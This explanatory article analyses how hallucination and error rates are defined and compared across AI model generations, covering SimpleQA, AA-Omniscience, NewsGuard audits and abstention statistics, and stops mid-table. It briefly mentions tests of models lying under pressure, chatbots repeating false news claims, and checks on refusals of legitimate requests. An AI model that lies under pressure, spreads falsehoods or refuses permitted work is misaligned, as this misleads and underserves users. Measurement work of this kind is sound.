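# Measuring whether factual reliability improves from one AI model generation to the next

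## What changes between two model versions, and what a fair comparison must hold fixed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state false things as fact. They misdate events, credit books to the wrong authors and cite court cases that never took place. Developers try to reduce such errors with each new model. They often measure the result, usually by comparing the new model with the one it replaces, and publish it in a system card, the technical report on a model's behaviour and risks that they release with the model.

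In a typical case, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscriptions, on August 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that, on a set of financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. There are similar claims about other developers' models. Three months later, Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Google's new model was the least likely to hallucinate on standard benchmark tests.

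Suppose a subscriber who asks ChatGPT about tax deadlines and drug doses reads the 68% figure. The new model is safer for that person to rely on only if several conditions hold. The subscriber's questions must resemble the ones OpenAI tested. If the new model makes fewer errors because it leaves more out, the subscriber must not need the missing details. The human or machine grading the answers must catch the new model's errors as reliably as the old one's. The subscriber must also be using the version OpenAI tested, at the same settings.

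### Fabrication, abstention and refusal

A fabrication, which most researchers and companies call a hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. Benchmarks such as MASK test for lying separately, by checking whether pressure can lead a model to assert something it believes to be false.

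People use "hallucination" more loosely than the definition suggests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company also tests for "input hallucinations", in which the model misdescribes its own context, for example by claiming to have a tool it wasn't given. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* covered 21 sources and did not pool their numbers, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

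A model abstains when, instead of answering, it says that it does not know or is not sure. It refuses when it declines on grounds of policy or safety, whether or not it could answer correctly. The two look alike because neither contains a false statement, but they change for different reasons. Developers adjust refusals deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, includes a check on whether the model refuses legitimate requests on sensitive topics. If a scorer counts refusals as abstentions, a stricter policy on medical questions will make the model look better at admitting ignorance.

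Given a short factual question with one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or not answer. Researchers often count these outcomes using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. The third outcome matters because a model that doesn't know the answer can still choose whether to guess. If asked for a stranger's birthday, it can name a date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, or it can abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, though it could have said it did not know or asked for more context. The researchers call their three-way split "deliberately simple". An answer that begins "I would guess" does not fit neatly into it, because a strict scorer might mark the answer wrong while a lenient one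 might treat the phrase as a fair warning.

Most chatbot answers are longer than a date or a name, and the three outcomes are too coarse for grading them. A reply about a medicine might give its dose, its main side effects, two interactions and the year it came onto the market. If only the year is wrong, marking the whole reply wrong overstates the problem, while marking it correct hides the error. Evaluators therefore split long answers into claims, which are single statements that someone can check as true or false. They can then report the share of claims that are false (the claim-level error rate) or the share of responses with at least one false claim (the response-level error rate). OpenAI publishes both, and its 68% figure concerns the response-level rate.

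Vague claims are hard to mark, and two evaluators may split the same paragraph into different numbers of claims. Abstentions are also harder to count in a long answer than on a short question. A model with low confidence in a drug's approval year can leave the year out, and the omission may show up only as a shorter answer.

### What can differ besides reliability

A fair comparison must specify the exact version of each model, because different versions can share a name. When OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chat, it kept the July version, under the same name, in its coding agent, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. The version of the older model can also vary, because OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest version of each earlier model, which may differ from the one first released to the public. Even when both versions are fixed, six other factors can change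 the measured error rate without any change in underlying reliability.

A fair comparison must first use the same prompts for both models. Any model will make more errors on a set with more obscure, recent or technical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the August release, describes three sets: ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual content, conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A model's error rate can differ from set to set, so if a company reports one set for the old model and another for the new, the difference in rates may be due to the prompts as well as the models.

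The answer rate, the share of questions the model answers, can also change. A model that starts declining hard questions will make fewer errors even if its factual knowledge has not improved.

Response length can also skew a comparison. Each additional claim is another chance to be wrong, so a model that writes less will have fewer responses containing an error, even if each claim is as likely to be false as before. This matters for the August release because OpenAI built it to give more focused answers and leave out unhelpful detail. On HealthBench, a test built on health conversations, its answers were on average about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, but they were slightly longer on a companion test for clinicians.

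Tests change too. Developers replace questions that have become too easy or have leaked into training data, and an unchanged model has a higher error rate on a harder version. Anthropic's false-premises test measures whether a model objects when a question assumes something untrue. The company made the test harder for Claude Mythos Preview, so the new scores are not comparable with those in its earlier system cards.

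A fair comparison must also use the same grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer or claim is true. A grader that searches the web will find errors that one without web access missed, and the measured error rate will rise. Language models now do much of the grading. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a ChatGPT model that compares each response with a reference answer. For the long answers in its recent system cards, OpenAI uses a grading model with web access. Reference answers can also be faulty. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources.

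Settings are the last of the six. Web search lets a model look up what it cannot recall, and greater reasoning effort (more computation before it answers) gives it more chance to catch a mistake, so either can lower the error rate of an unchanged model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones, with reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High, and a separate Pro option that runs on GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT therefore has no single error rate. Evaluators can also get settings wrong without noticing. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after publishing the model's card because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

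A comparison within one system card is usually better controlled than a comparison across two. In the August card, OpenAI ran old and new models on the same kinds of prompts and describes one grading method for all of them, which holds several items on the list fixed. The design does not control how often the models answer or how long their answers are. Across cards, the prompts and the grader may differ too. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare its current scores with those in earlier cards. This caution is about its tests of disallowed content, but the same reasons apply to tests of factual errors.

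### Three questions behind one number

A fall in the error rate can mean that the model can answer more questions correctly, that it is better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly, or that its users encounter fewer false statements. A new model can achieve one of these without the others, though announcements tend not to distinguish them.

Here, one model knows more than another if it answers more questions correctly when it has to give an answer. Testing this means giving both models the same questions, turning off web search and requiring a best guess every time, so that differences in caution don't affect the scores. The questions should be open-ended, such as asking for a person's birthday, because blind guessing then almost never succeeds, whereas it gets about a quarter of the answers right on a multiple-choice test with four options.

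Recognising ignorance is a different skill from knowing facts. Kalai and colleagues compare a reliable model to a good student, who has learned the material and can also tell when a guess is worth making. Having more knowledge can even make the second skill harder. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori: a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. A model can also abstain often without singling out the questions it would get wrong. If it declined half of all questions at random, its right and wrong answers would both fall by half. A fair test lets both models abstain, and either tells both the penalty for a wrong answer or compares them at the same answer rate. It then checks whether the questions each model declines are the ones it would have got wrong.

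Subscribers are most concerned with whether they will encounter fewer false statements, and measuring that calls for nearly the opposite design. The prompts should be a representative sample of what people ask, and each model should run with its default search, effort and length settings. The tests in OpenAI's system cards are not designed to measure this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that the company chose prompts on which the model was most likely to hallucinate and that the resulting rates do not reflect the average user's experience. Such a test can still show which of two models handles hard cases better.

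| Question | Prompts | Abstention | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know more? | The same open-ended questions for both models | Both models must guess | Search off, equal reasoning effort |
| Does it recognise better what it does not know? | The same questions, including some that each model cannot answer | Both may abstain, at the same answer rate or the same stated cost per error | The same for both |
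| Do its users meet fewer false statements? | A representative sample of real conversations | Whatever each model does by default | Whatever each model's users have |

A model that makes fewer false statements can still leave its user with more false beliefs. Suppose an old model gave a user 100 false statements in a year, and the user caught 70 by checking and believed the other 30. The new model gives only 40, but the user stopped checking after reading its announcement and now believes all 40. False statements also differ in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym is less harmful than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

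An analyst has to choose the question before adjusting the data, because the question determines what counts as a distortion. If the question is whether the new model knows more, the analyst should remove the effect of its shorter answers, since a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. But if the question is what users encounter, the shorter answers are part of the improvement, and removing their effect would hide a real benefit. Similarly, web search contaminates a test of what the model can recall but belongs in a test of the product. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. An analyst who has not named the estimand can choose adjustments afterwards that make the new model look better or worse, even if all the arithmetic is correct.

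### Two borrowed methods

Other fields have long had to compare results obtained under different conditions, and two of their methods suit this problem well. The first is from educational testing. Exam boards write new questions for each sitting, and the versions always differ slightly in difficulty, so a raw score of 60 in May may represent the same ability as 63 in October. Equating converts scores on one version to the scale of the other so that they are interchangeable, often using anchor items, which are questions that appear in both. Linking is a broader term that also covers weaker conversions, which do not make scores interchangeable.

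The second comes from health statistics. A hospital that admits sicker patients will record more deaths than its neighbour even if its care is equally good, so statisticians adjust for case mix, the mix of patients each hospital treats. One method, standardization, recalculates both death rates as if the hospitals had treated the same mix of patients. A chatbot's case mix is the set of prompts it receives, by topic, difficulty, stakes and type of user. It can shift after an upgrade if people start asking the new model questions they would not have trusted the old one to answer.

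## How the headline rates are calculated

Suppose a model is asked 100 short factual questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and says it does not know the other 20. Its developer could truthfully publish an error rate of 20%, 25% or 50%, depending on whether it divides the 20 wrong answers by all 100 questions, the 80 the model tried to answer, or the 40 it did not answer correctly.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
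|---|---|---|
| Error share | wrong ÷ all questions | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Error rate when answering | wrong ÷ questions answered | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| Error rate when not correct | wrong ÷ (all questions − correct) | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | 60 − 20 = 40 |

The error share equals the answer rate times the error rate when answering (80% × 25%). It also equals the share of questions the model did not get right times the error rate when not correct (40% × 50%). It can therefore never be larger than either of these error rates. The error share also equals accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, minus the net score.

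The term "hallucination rate" can refer to different formulas. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which compares eleven models on multiple-choice questions, uses it for the error share. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well medical assistants remember a patient's details, uses it for the error rate when not correct. The model in the example would have a hallucination rate of 20% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

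### SimpleQA and its F-score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Human trainers wrote the questions, and OpenAI kept a question only if a second trainer independently gave the same answer. The trainers also had to write questions that OpenAI's own models answered incorrectly in at least one of four responses.

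Wei and colleagues reported the share of all questions a model got right and its "correct given attempted", which is 100% minus the error rate when answering. They combined the two into an F-score, the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. It works out as 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + 2 × wrong + not attempted). Their published counts for three models, all long since superseded, are enough to calculate every measure:

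| Model | Correct | Wrong (error share) | Not attempted | Error rate when answering | Error rate when not correct | Net score | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% | 21% | −14.5 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 56% | 51% | −7.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 98% | −22.6 | 38.4 |

Each model ranks first on at least one measure. Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest error share, although about four in five of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest error rate when answering and the best net score. GPT-4o has the highest F-score, even though it answered three in five of all questions wrongly.

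The F-score favours GPT-4o because it rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues showed that guessing always raises a model's expected score when the model is at least 50% sure, but the actual threshold is lower. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds one to the F-score's denominator and, if the guess is right, two to its numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds about half the current F-score, which is 19% for GPT-4o.

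Two models can also have the same F-score but give very different numbers of wrong answers. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30 and gets 70% wrong. A model that answers only about a quarter of the questions and gets 80% of those right has nearly the same F-score, but gives wrong answers to only about 5% of all questions.

Wei and colleagues proposed an alternative without this loophole that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted answers right, which none of the models they tested did. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the test to 1,000 cleaned questions but kept the F-score, and the technical report *Thomson* (2026) still uses both.

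### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience uses a version of the penalty score. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released the test in November 2025, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *AA-Omniscience*. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

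An automated agent running on GPT-5 writes the questions. It takes facts from authoritative sources, turns them into questions with short, exact answers, and revises or discards those that are ambiguous or make sense only to someone with the source in hand. One draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases fit, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tried the questions on models from several developers to keep the set difficult. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English and that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models of the same family.

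Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

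The "not attempted" grade covers abstentions, refusals and some hedged guesses. If a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, the AA-Omniscience grader is instructed to mark the question as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, a wrong guess is incorrect even if it is hedged. A model that learns to hedge could therefore improve on AA-Omniscience but not on SimpleQA.

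A correct answer earns +1, an incorrect one −1, and an abstention or partially correct answer 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis called it the Omniscience Index until version 1.1. Guessing raises the score, on average, only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. In its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company argued that tests with no penalty for errors encourage models to attempt every question. That may be useful in coding, where a failed attempt can still help, but a made-up fact doesn't help in the same way.

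Because of the penalty, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first results, with a score of 0. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

Besides accuracy and the net score, Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model answered incorrectly, answered partially correctly or did not attempt. In October 2026, the company replaced the question set with the 3,000 questions of version 1.1, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

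### The arithmetic on published figures

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported that it had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model answered 37% of all questions incorrectly (86% of 43%), not 86%. This matches the net score of 20 (57 − 37) on the benchmark's results page at the time, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The remaining 6% were abstentions or partially correct answers, so between 37% and 39% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave were wrong.

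By the same arithmetic, some models differ less in their share of wrong answers than in their hallucination rates. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 33, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and a net score of 26. These figures imply that Gemini answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and Opus about 20%. The shares are close because Opus was more likely to decline when it did not have the right answer, but Gemini had the right answer more often.

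The most accurate model on the current version is Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gave it an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its error rate when not correct is about 57% (12 out of 21). Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so the exact error share could be anywhere from 11% to 13%, and the exact rate from 51% to 63%. GPT-5.5's 86% comes from the old question set and cannot serve as a baseline for this figure.

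Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to very small models, which rarely answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, on the original version. It attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right. Its hallucination rate was 22%, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the 92% of questions it did not get right, so it answered 20% of all questions incorrectly, or about 70% of those it attempted.

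MiniCPM5-1B, a small model from the Chinese developer OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in September 2026, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its net score of −1 means that it answered no more than about 1% of the questions correctly. On *MiniCPM5-1B*, the page where OpenBMB distributes the model, a user asked whether a result that beat the leading models was a mistake. The reply was that a small model can get such a rate by frequently declining to answer, and that the rate should be read together with accuracy and answer rate.

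Large models can have low rates too. In December, two large Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates on version 1.1, at 4%, ahead of the small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Since the error share cannot exceed the error rate when not correct, both Google models answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly. Both were also outside the top three on net score. Third place scored 64, so neither model can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers and more wrong answers than either Google model.

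### Why the rate when not correct is unstable across generations

The error rate when not correct counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a question drops out of the denominator once a new model learns the answer. The remaining questions tend to be harder ones, about obscure facts or facts for which a plausible wrong answer is easy to find. The old and new models' rates are therefore calculated on different sets of questions, even when both models took the same test.

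An invented upgrade shows what this can do. Both models face the same 100 questions.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 75 |
| Wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Not attempted | 25 | 10 |
| Error share | 25% | 15% |
| Error rate when answering | 33% | 17% |
| Error rate when not correct | 50% | 60% |
| Net score | 25 | 60 |

The new model has learned the answers to 25 questions, of which the old model got 10 wrong and declined 15. On the 25 questions that neither can answer, both models guess wrongly on 15 and decline 10. The new model is no more likely to answer any given question wrongly, and it gives 40% fewer false answers overall, but its "hallucination rate" has risen from 50% to 60%.

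The distortion can also lower the rate. If 20 of the 25 newly learned answers had replaced wrong ones and only 5 had replaced abstentions, 5 wrong answers and 20 abstentions would remain. The rate would have fallen from 50% to 20%, again without any change in how the model treats a question it cannot answer.

High accuracy also makes the error rate when not correct more sensitive to small changes. Suppose 15 of a model's abstentions become wrong answers on a 3,000-question test. Its error share rises by half a point whatever its accuracy, but its error rate when not correct rises by one point if it gets half the questions right and by ten points if it gets 95% right. In a milder case, Claude Fable 5.1's error rate when not correct was nine points above its predecessor's, while its error share was only about two points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

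### The case for the rate when not correct

The error share can also mislead, because it falls when a model learns more facts, even if the model still guesses instead of declining every time it doesn't have the answer. A measure of this guessing needs to exclude the questions the model got right.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference in 38.8% of cases. Llama fabricated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. Llama's error rate when not correct was therefore 49%, and Gemma's was 96%. Greater knowledge in Llama cannot explain this gap, since the two models were equally accurate.

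This behaviour matters when a model can search the web, because it has to detect that it lacks an answer before it looks one up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit such uses well.

Even so, "not correct" only approximates "did not know". An abstention counts in the model's favour even if the model would have answered correctly. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, point out that nobody can directly observe which abstentions were unnecessary. They estimate the number by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before retraining and declines afterwards.

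In one test, researchers retrained Gemma-2-9B to abstain on questions it had previously answered wrongly, then gave it a set of trivia questions. Its wrong answers fell from 22.0% of all questions to 6.9%. Its error rate when not correct, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, fell from 96% to 19%. But nearly half of its abstentions were on questions the original model had answered correctly, and the rate doesn't distinguish these from cases where the model recognised that it didn't know the answer.

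Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index, and gives accuracy twice the weight. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would still get a third of the benchmark's points, because its hallucination rate would be zero.

No single measure is enough to answer all three questions that a claim of progress can raise, and each is enough to answer even one only under certain conditions.

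| Measure | Which question it answers | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the model know more? | The same questions, with both models required to guess |
| Error share | Do its users meet fewer false statements? | Questions and settings that match real use |
| Error rate when answering | None alone; it gives the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has given one | The same questions and similar answer rates |
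| Error rate when not correct | Does it recognise better what it does not know? | The same questions, similar accuracy and few unnecessary abstentions |
| Net score | None alone; it combines knowledge and caution | Agreement that one wrong answer cancels one right answer |
| F-score | None alone; it combines accuracy with the error rate when answering | The same questions and similar answer rates |

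## How abstention can hide or exaggerate progress

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it presented gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, another small reasoning model. On SimpleQA, without web search, the new model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the old one, but also slightly fewer right answers.

| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
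| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Not answered | 1 | 52 |
| Error rate when answering | 76% | 54% |
| Error rate when not correct | 99% | 33% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the 75% and 26% as "hallucination rates" and leaves out the abstentions. A month later, OpenAI published the percentages of right, wrong and unanswered questions, which add up to 100%, so the hallucination rate here is the percentage of all questions answered wrongly. That rate fell by about two-thirds. Per 100 questions, the new model gave 49 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones, and it left 51 more unanswered.

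Skipping questions at random would have produced most of this fall. If o4-mini had answered only 48 questions, chosen at random, it would have got about 12 right and 36 wrong. That accounts for 39 of the 49 avoided errors. The other 10 must come from greater knowledge or from skill at picking which questions to decline.

We can't tell which from the figures, because nobody made the new model guess on the 52 questions it declined. If it had guessed, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 22%, with every guess wrong, to 74%, with every guess right. Only two or three correct guesses would have brought it level with o4-mini, so the model's knowledge may have grown even though its number of right answers did not.

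### More errors alongside more right answers

A drop in abstention can also make an upgrade look like a setback. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared o3 with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. Accuracy rose from 47% to 59%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 16% to 33%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, but said it needed more research to understand the cause.

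The card does not give the denominator of the hallucination rate, though it describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers. The published accuracy and hallucination rate cannot both be shares of attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63%. The denominator is most likely all questions, as in the GPT-5 card four months later. If that is right, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. If OpenAI instead divided wrong answers by attempted ones, o1 answered 9% of all questions wrongly and o3 29%, so the share of wrong answers rose under either reading.

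For every hundred questions asked, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Of the questions each model answered, o3 got 36% wrong, compared with 25% for o1. The totals do not show whether o3 was less reliable on the questions o1 answered, or did just as well on those and also answered harder ones, getting 12 of the extra 29 right. They also do not prove that o3 had more factual knowledge, since o1 would have matched o3's 59 right answers per hundred by guessing correctly on a third of the questions it skipped.

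A larger shift of this kind took place in chatbots' answers about the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited leading chatbots since July 2024. Each audit, as described in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, tests chatbots on ten false claims in circulation, with three prompts for each claim. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, another assumes it is true, and the third imitates someone trying to produce misinformation. Analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

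In NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), 18% of responses repeated a false claim. A year later the share was 35%, as reported in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same period. The July audits show the opposite trend, according to figures in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

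| Audit | False claim repeated | No response | Debunked | False, as a share of responses that took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false claims between the two Augusts to web search. Instead of citing their training cutoff or declining to comment on sensitive topics, chatbots had started to rely on unreliable web pages. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that developers had also updated their chatbots to answer more prompts, and that both changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts but more prone to spreading falsehoods on others. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which counts non-responses as well as false claims, fell from 49% to 35%. The same two audits can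 therefore be reported as a near doubling of errors or as a drop of more than a quarter in failures.

The drop in non-responses does not explain the whole August increase, because the false share also rose among responses that took a position. The prompts that chatbots used to decline may have been harder than the rest, and the August 2025 claims may have been harder than those of August 2024, since NewsGuard picks new claims every month. The company suggested that July 2025 was an easy month, with fewer fast-moving stories for fact-checkers to catch up with. The false share fell by a third between the two Julys but nearly doubled between the two Augusts, so neither comparison is a sound measure of the year's change. In both comparisons, non-responses almost disappeared and debunks became more common.

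### Answer rates within one model family

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap in answer rates between two OpenAI models. Its 194 multiple-choice questions came from research papers on the Arctic. For each paper, one language model picked out the main finding and another wrote a question about it. A third tried to work out the answer from the evidence without seeing the proposed answer, and a separate check compared the two. The researchers kept a wrong option only if the paper contradicted it, because a statement can be true even if a paper doesn't mention it.

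Each question came in two forms. One offered the right answer, three wrong ones, and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models answered each form three times at high reasoning effort.

When the right answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and Astra 63.0%. The two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, and the three Claude models abstained between 36% and 49% of the time. Combining these rates with Wilcox and colleagues' published accuracy figures gives approximate totals for the two OpenAI models.

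| Per 100 questions with the right answer on offer | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 58 | 34 |
| Wrong | 42 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 63 |
| Error rate when answering | 42% | 8% |

Astra looks far more reliable when judged by its error rate, but far less useful when judged by its number of right answers. Its results on the other form of the questions, which leaves out the right answer, suggest that it does not abstain in response to every option being wrong. Astra had chosen the right answer on about 34 of every 100 questions. When that option was removed, its abstentions rose by only 11 per 100, while its wrong answers rose from about 3 to about 26.

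No Arctic scientist reviewed any of the test's questions, and the researchers did not measure how many are faulty. They used a single prompt, and choosing an abstention option from a list is different from volunteering "I don't know" in a conversation, so the 63% is not an estimate of how often Astra declines in ordinary use. The test does show that two models from the same company, given the same prompt, can differ in answer rate by more than 60 points.

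### Each model chooses its own questions

A model's error rate when answering covers only the questions it answered. If two models abstain on different questions, their error rates are measured on different sets of questions, just as two students' marks would be if each skipped the exam questions they found hardest and was graded only on the rest.

In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat abstentions as missing data and define a model's counterfactual score as its expected performance if it had not been allowed to abstain. Accuracy on answered questions equals this score when the skipped questions are a random sample, an assumption Choe and colleagues call unrealistic. A model that skips the questions it is likely to get wrong will score higher on the questions it answers than it would on all of them.

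An evaluator can try to recover the missing answers by telling the model to guess. If that is impossible, Choe and colleagues show how to use the answers the model did give to estimate the score it would have received had it answered every question. Their method requires that the test data be independent of the training data and that the model have some chance of answering each question. If the model always declines certain questions, no statistical method can recover this score, because its answers to them could be arbitrarily bad.

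A simpler comparison needs no hidden answers. The evaluator gives both models the same questions and sorts the questions into four groups by which models answered. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Who answered | Questions | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 45 | 40 | 38 |
| Only the old model | 35 | 12 | – |
| Only the new model | 5 | – | 4 |
| Neither | 15 | – | – |

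The old model answered 80 questions and got 28 wrong, so its error rate when answering was 35%. The new model answered 50 and got 8 wrong, a rate of 16%. But on the 45 questions that both answered, the new model made 7 errors and the old one made 5. The new model's error rate was lower because it declined 35 questions that the old model had answered, 23 of them incorrectly. A developer could truthfully say that the new model's answers are more often right, but not that it is more accurate on the same questions.

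Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients die during a trial. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* explains that in a trial measuring quality of life after a year, the outcome is undefined for anyone who has died. If a treatment saves the frailest patients, it may lower the survivors' average quality of life without harming anyone. A model that starts answering harder questions can look worse for the same reason.

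Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced a general method for such cases in 2002, called principal stratification. It builds on an idea *Informed decision‐making* explains: each patient has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, but only one can be observed. Analysts group patients by what would happen to them under both treatments and compare outcomes only within a group. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* applies the method to feeding tubes. It divides patients into those who would live with or without the tube, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. The effect on quality of life is defined only for the first group. In a comparison of two language models, the models correspond to the treatments, the questions to the patients, and answering to survival.

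A standard criticism of the method, which *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* repeats, is that nobody can identify the patients who would survive under both treatments, since each patient receives only one. This criticism largely does not apply to language models, because an evaluator can put the same question to both models. Models do not always behave the same way twice, so the evaluator should ask each question several times.

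If both models answered only a small group of the same questions, a result for that group may be of little use in making a decision. Those questions will also tend to be easier, since neither model abstained on them. The comparison should therefore include the sizes of all four groups.

### What the totals can show

Developers often publish only totals, but these are enough to set limits on how well the other model did on the questions that the more cautious model answered. Suppose the more cautious model answered *n* questions out of 100, and the other model got *c* of the 100 right. The other model then got at most the smaller of *n* and *c* right on those *n* questions, and at least *n* + *c* − 100, or zero if that is negative.

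In the SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 questions and got 22 right. In all, o4-mini got 24 right, and anywhere from 0 to 24 of those could be among the same 48 questions. The totals therefore do not show which model was more accurate on those 48. The table gives the limits for this pair and three others.

| Test | More cautious model | Questions it answered | Its right answers | The other model's possible right answers on those questions |
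|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 48 | 22 | o4-mini: 0 to 24 |
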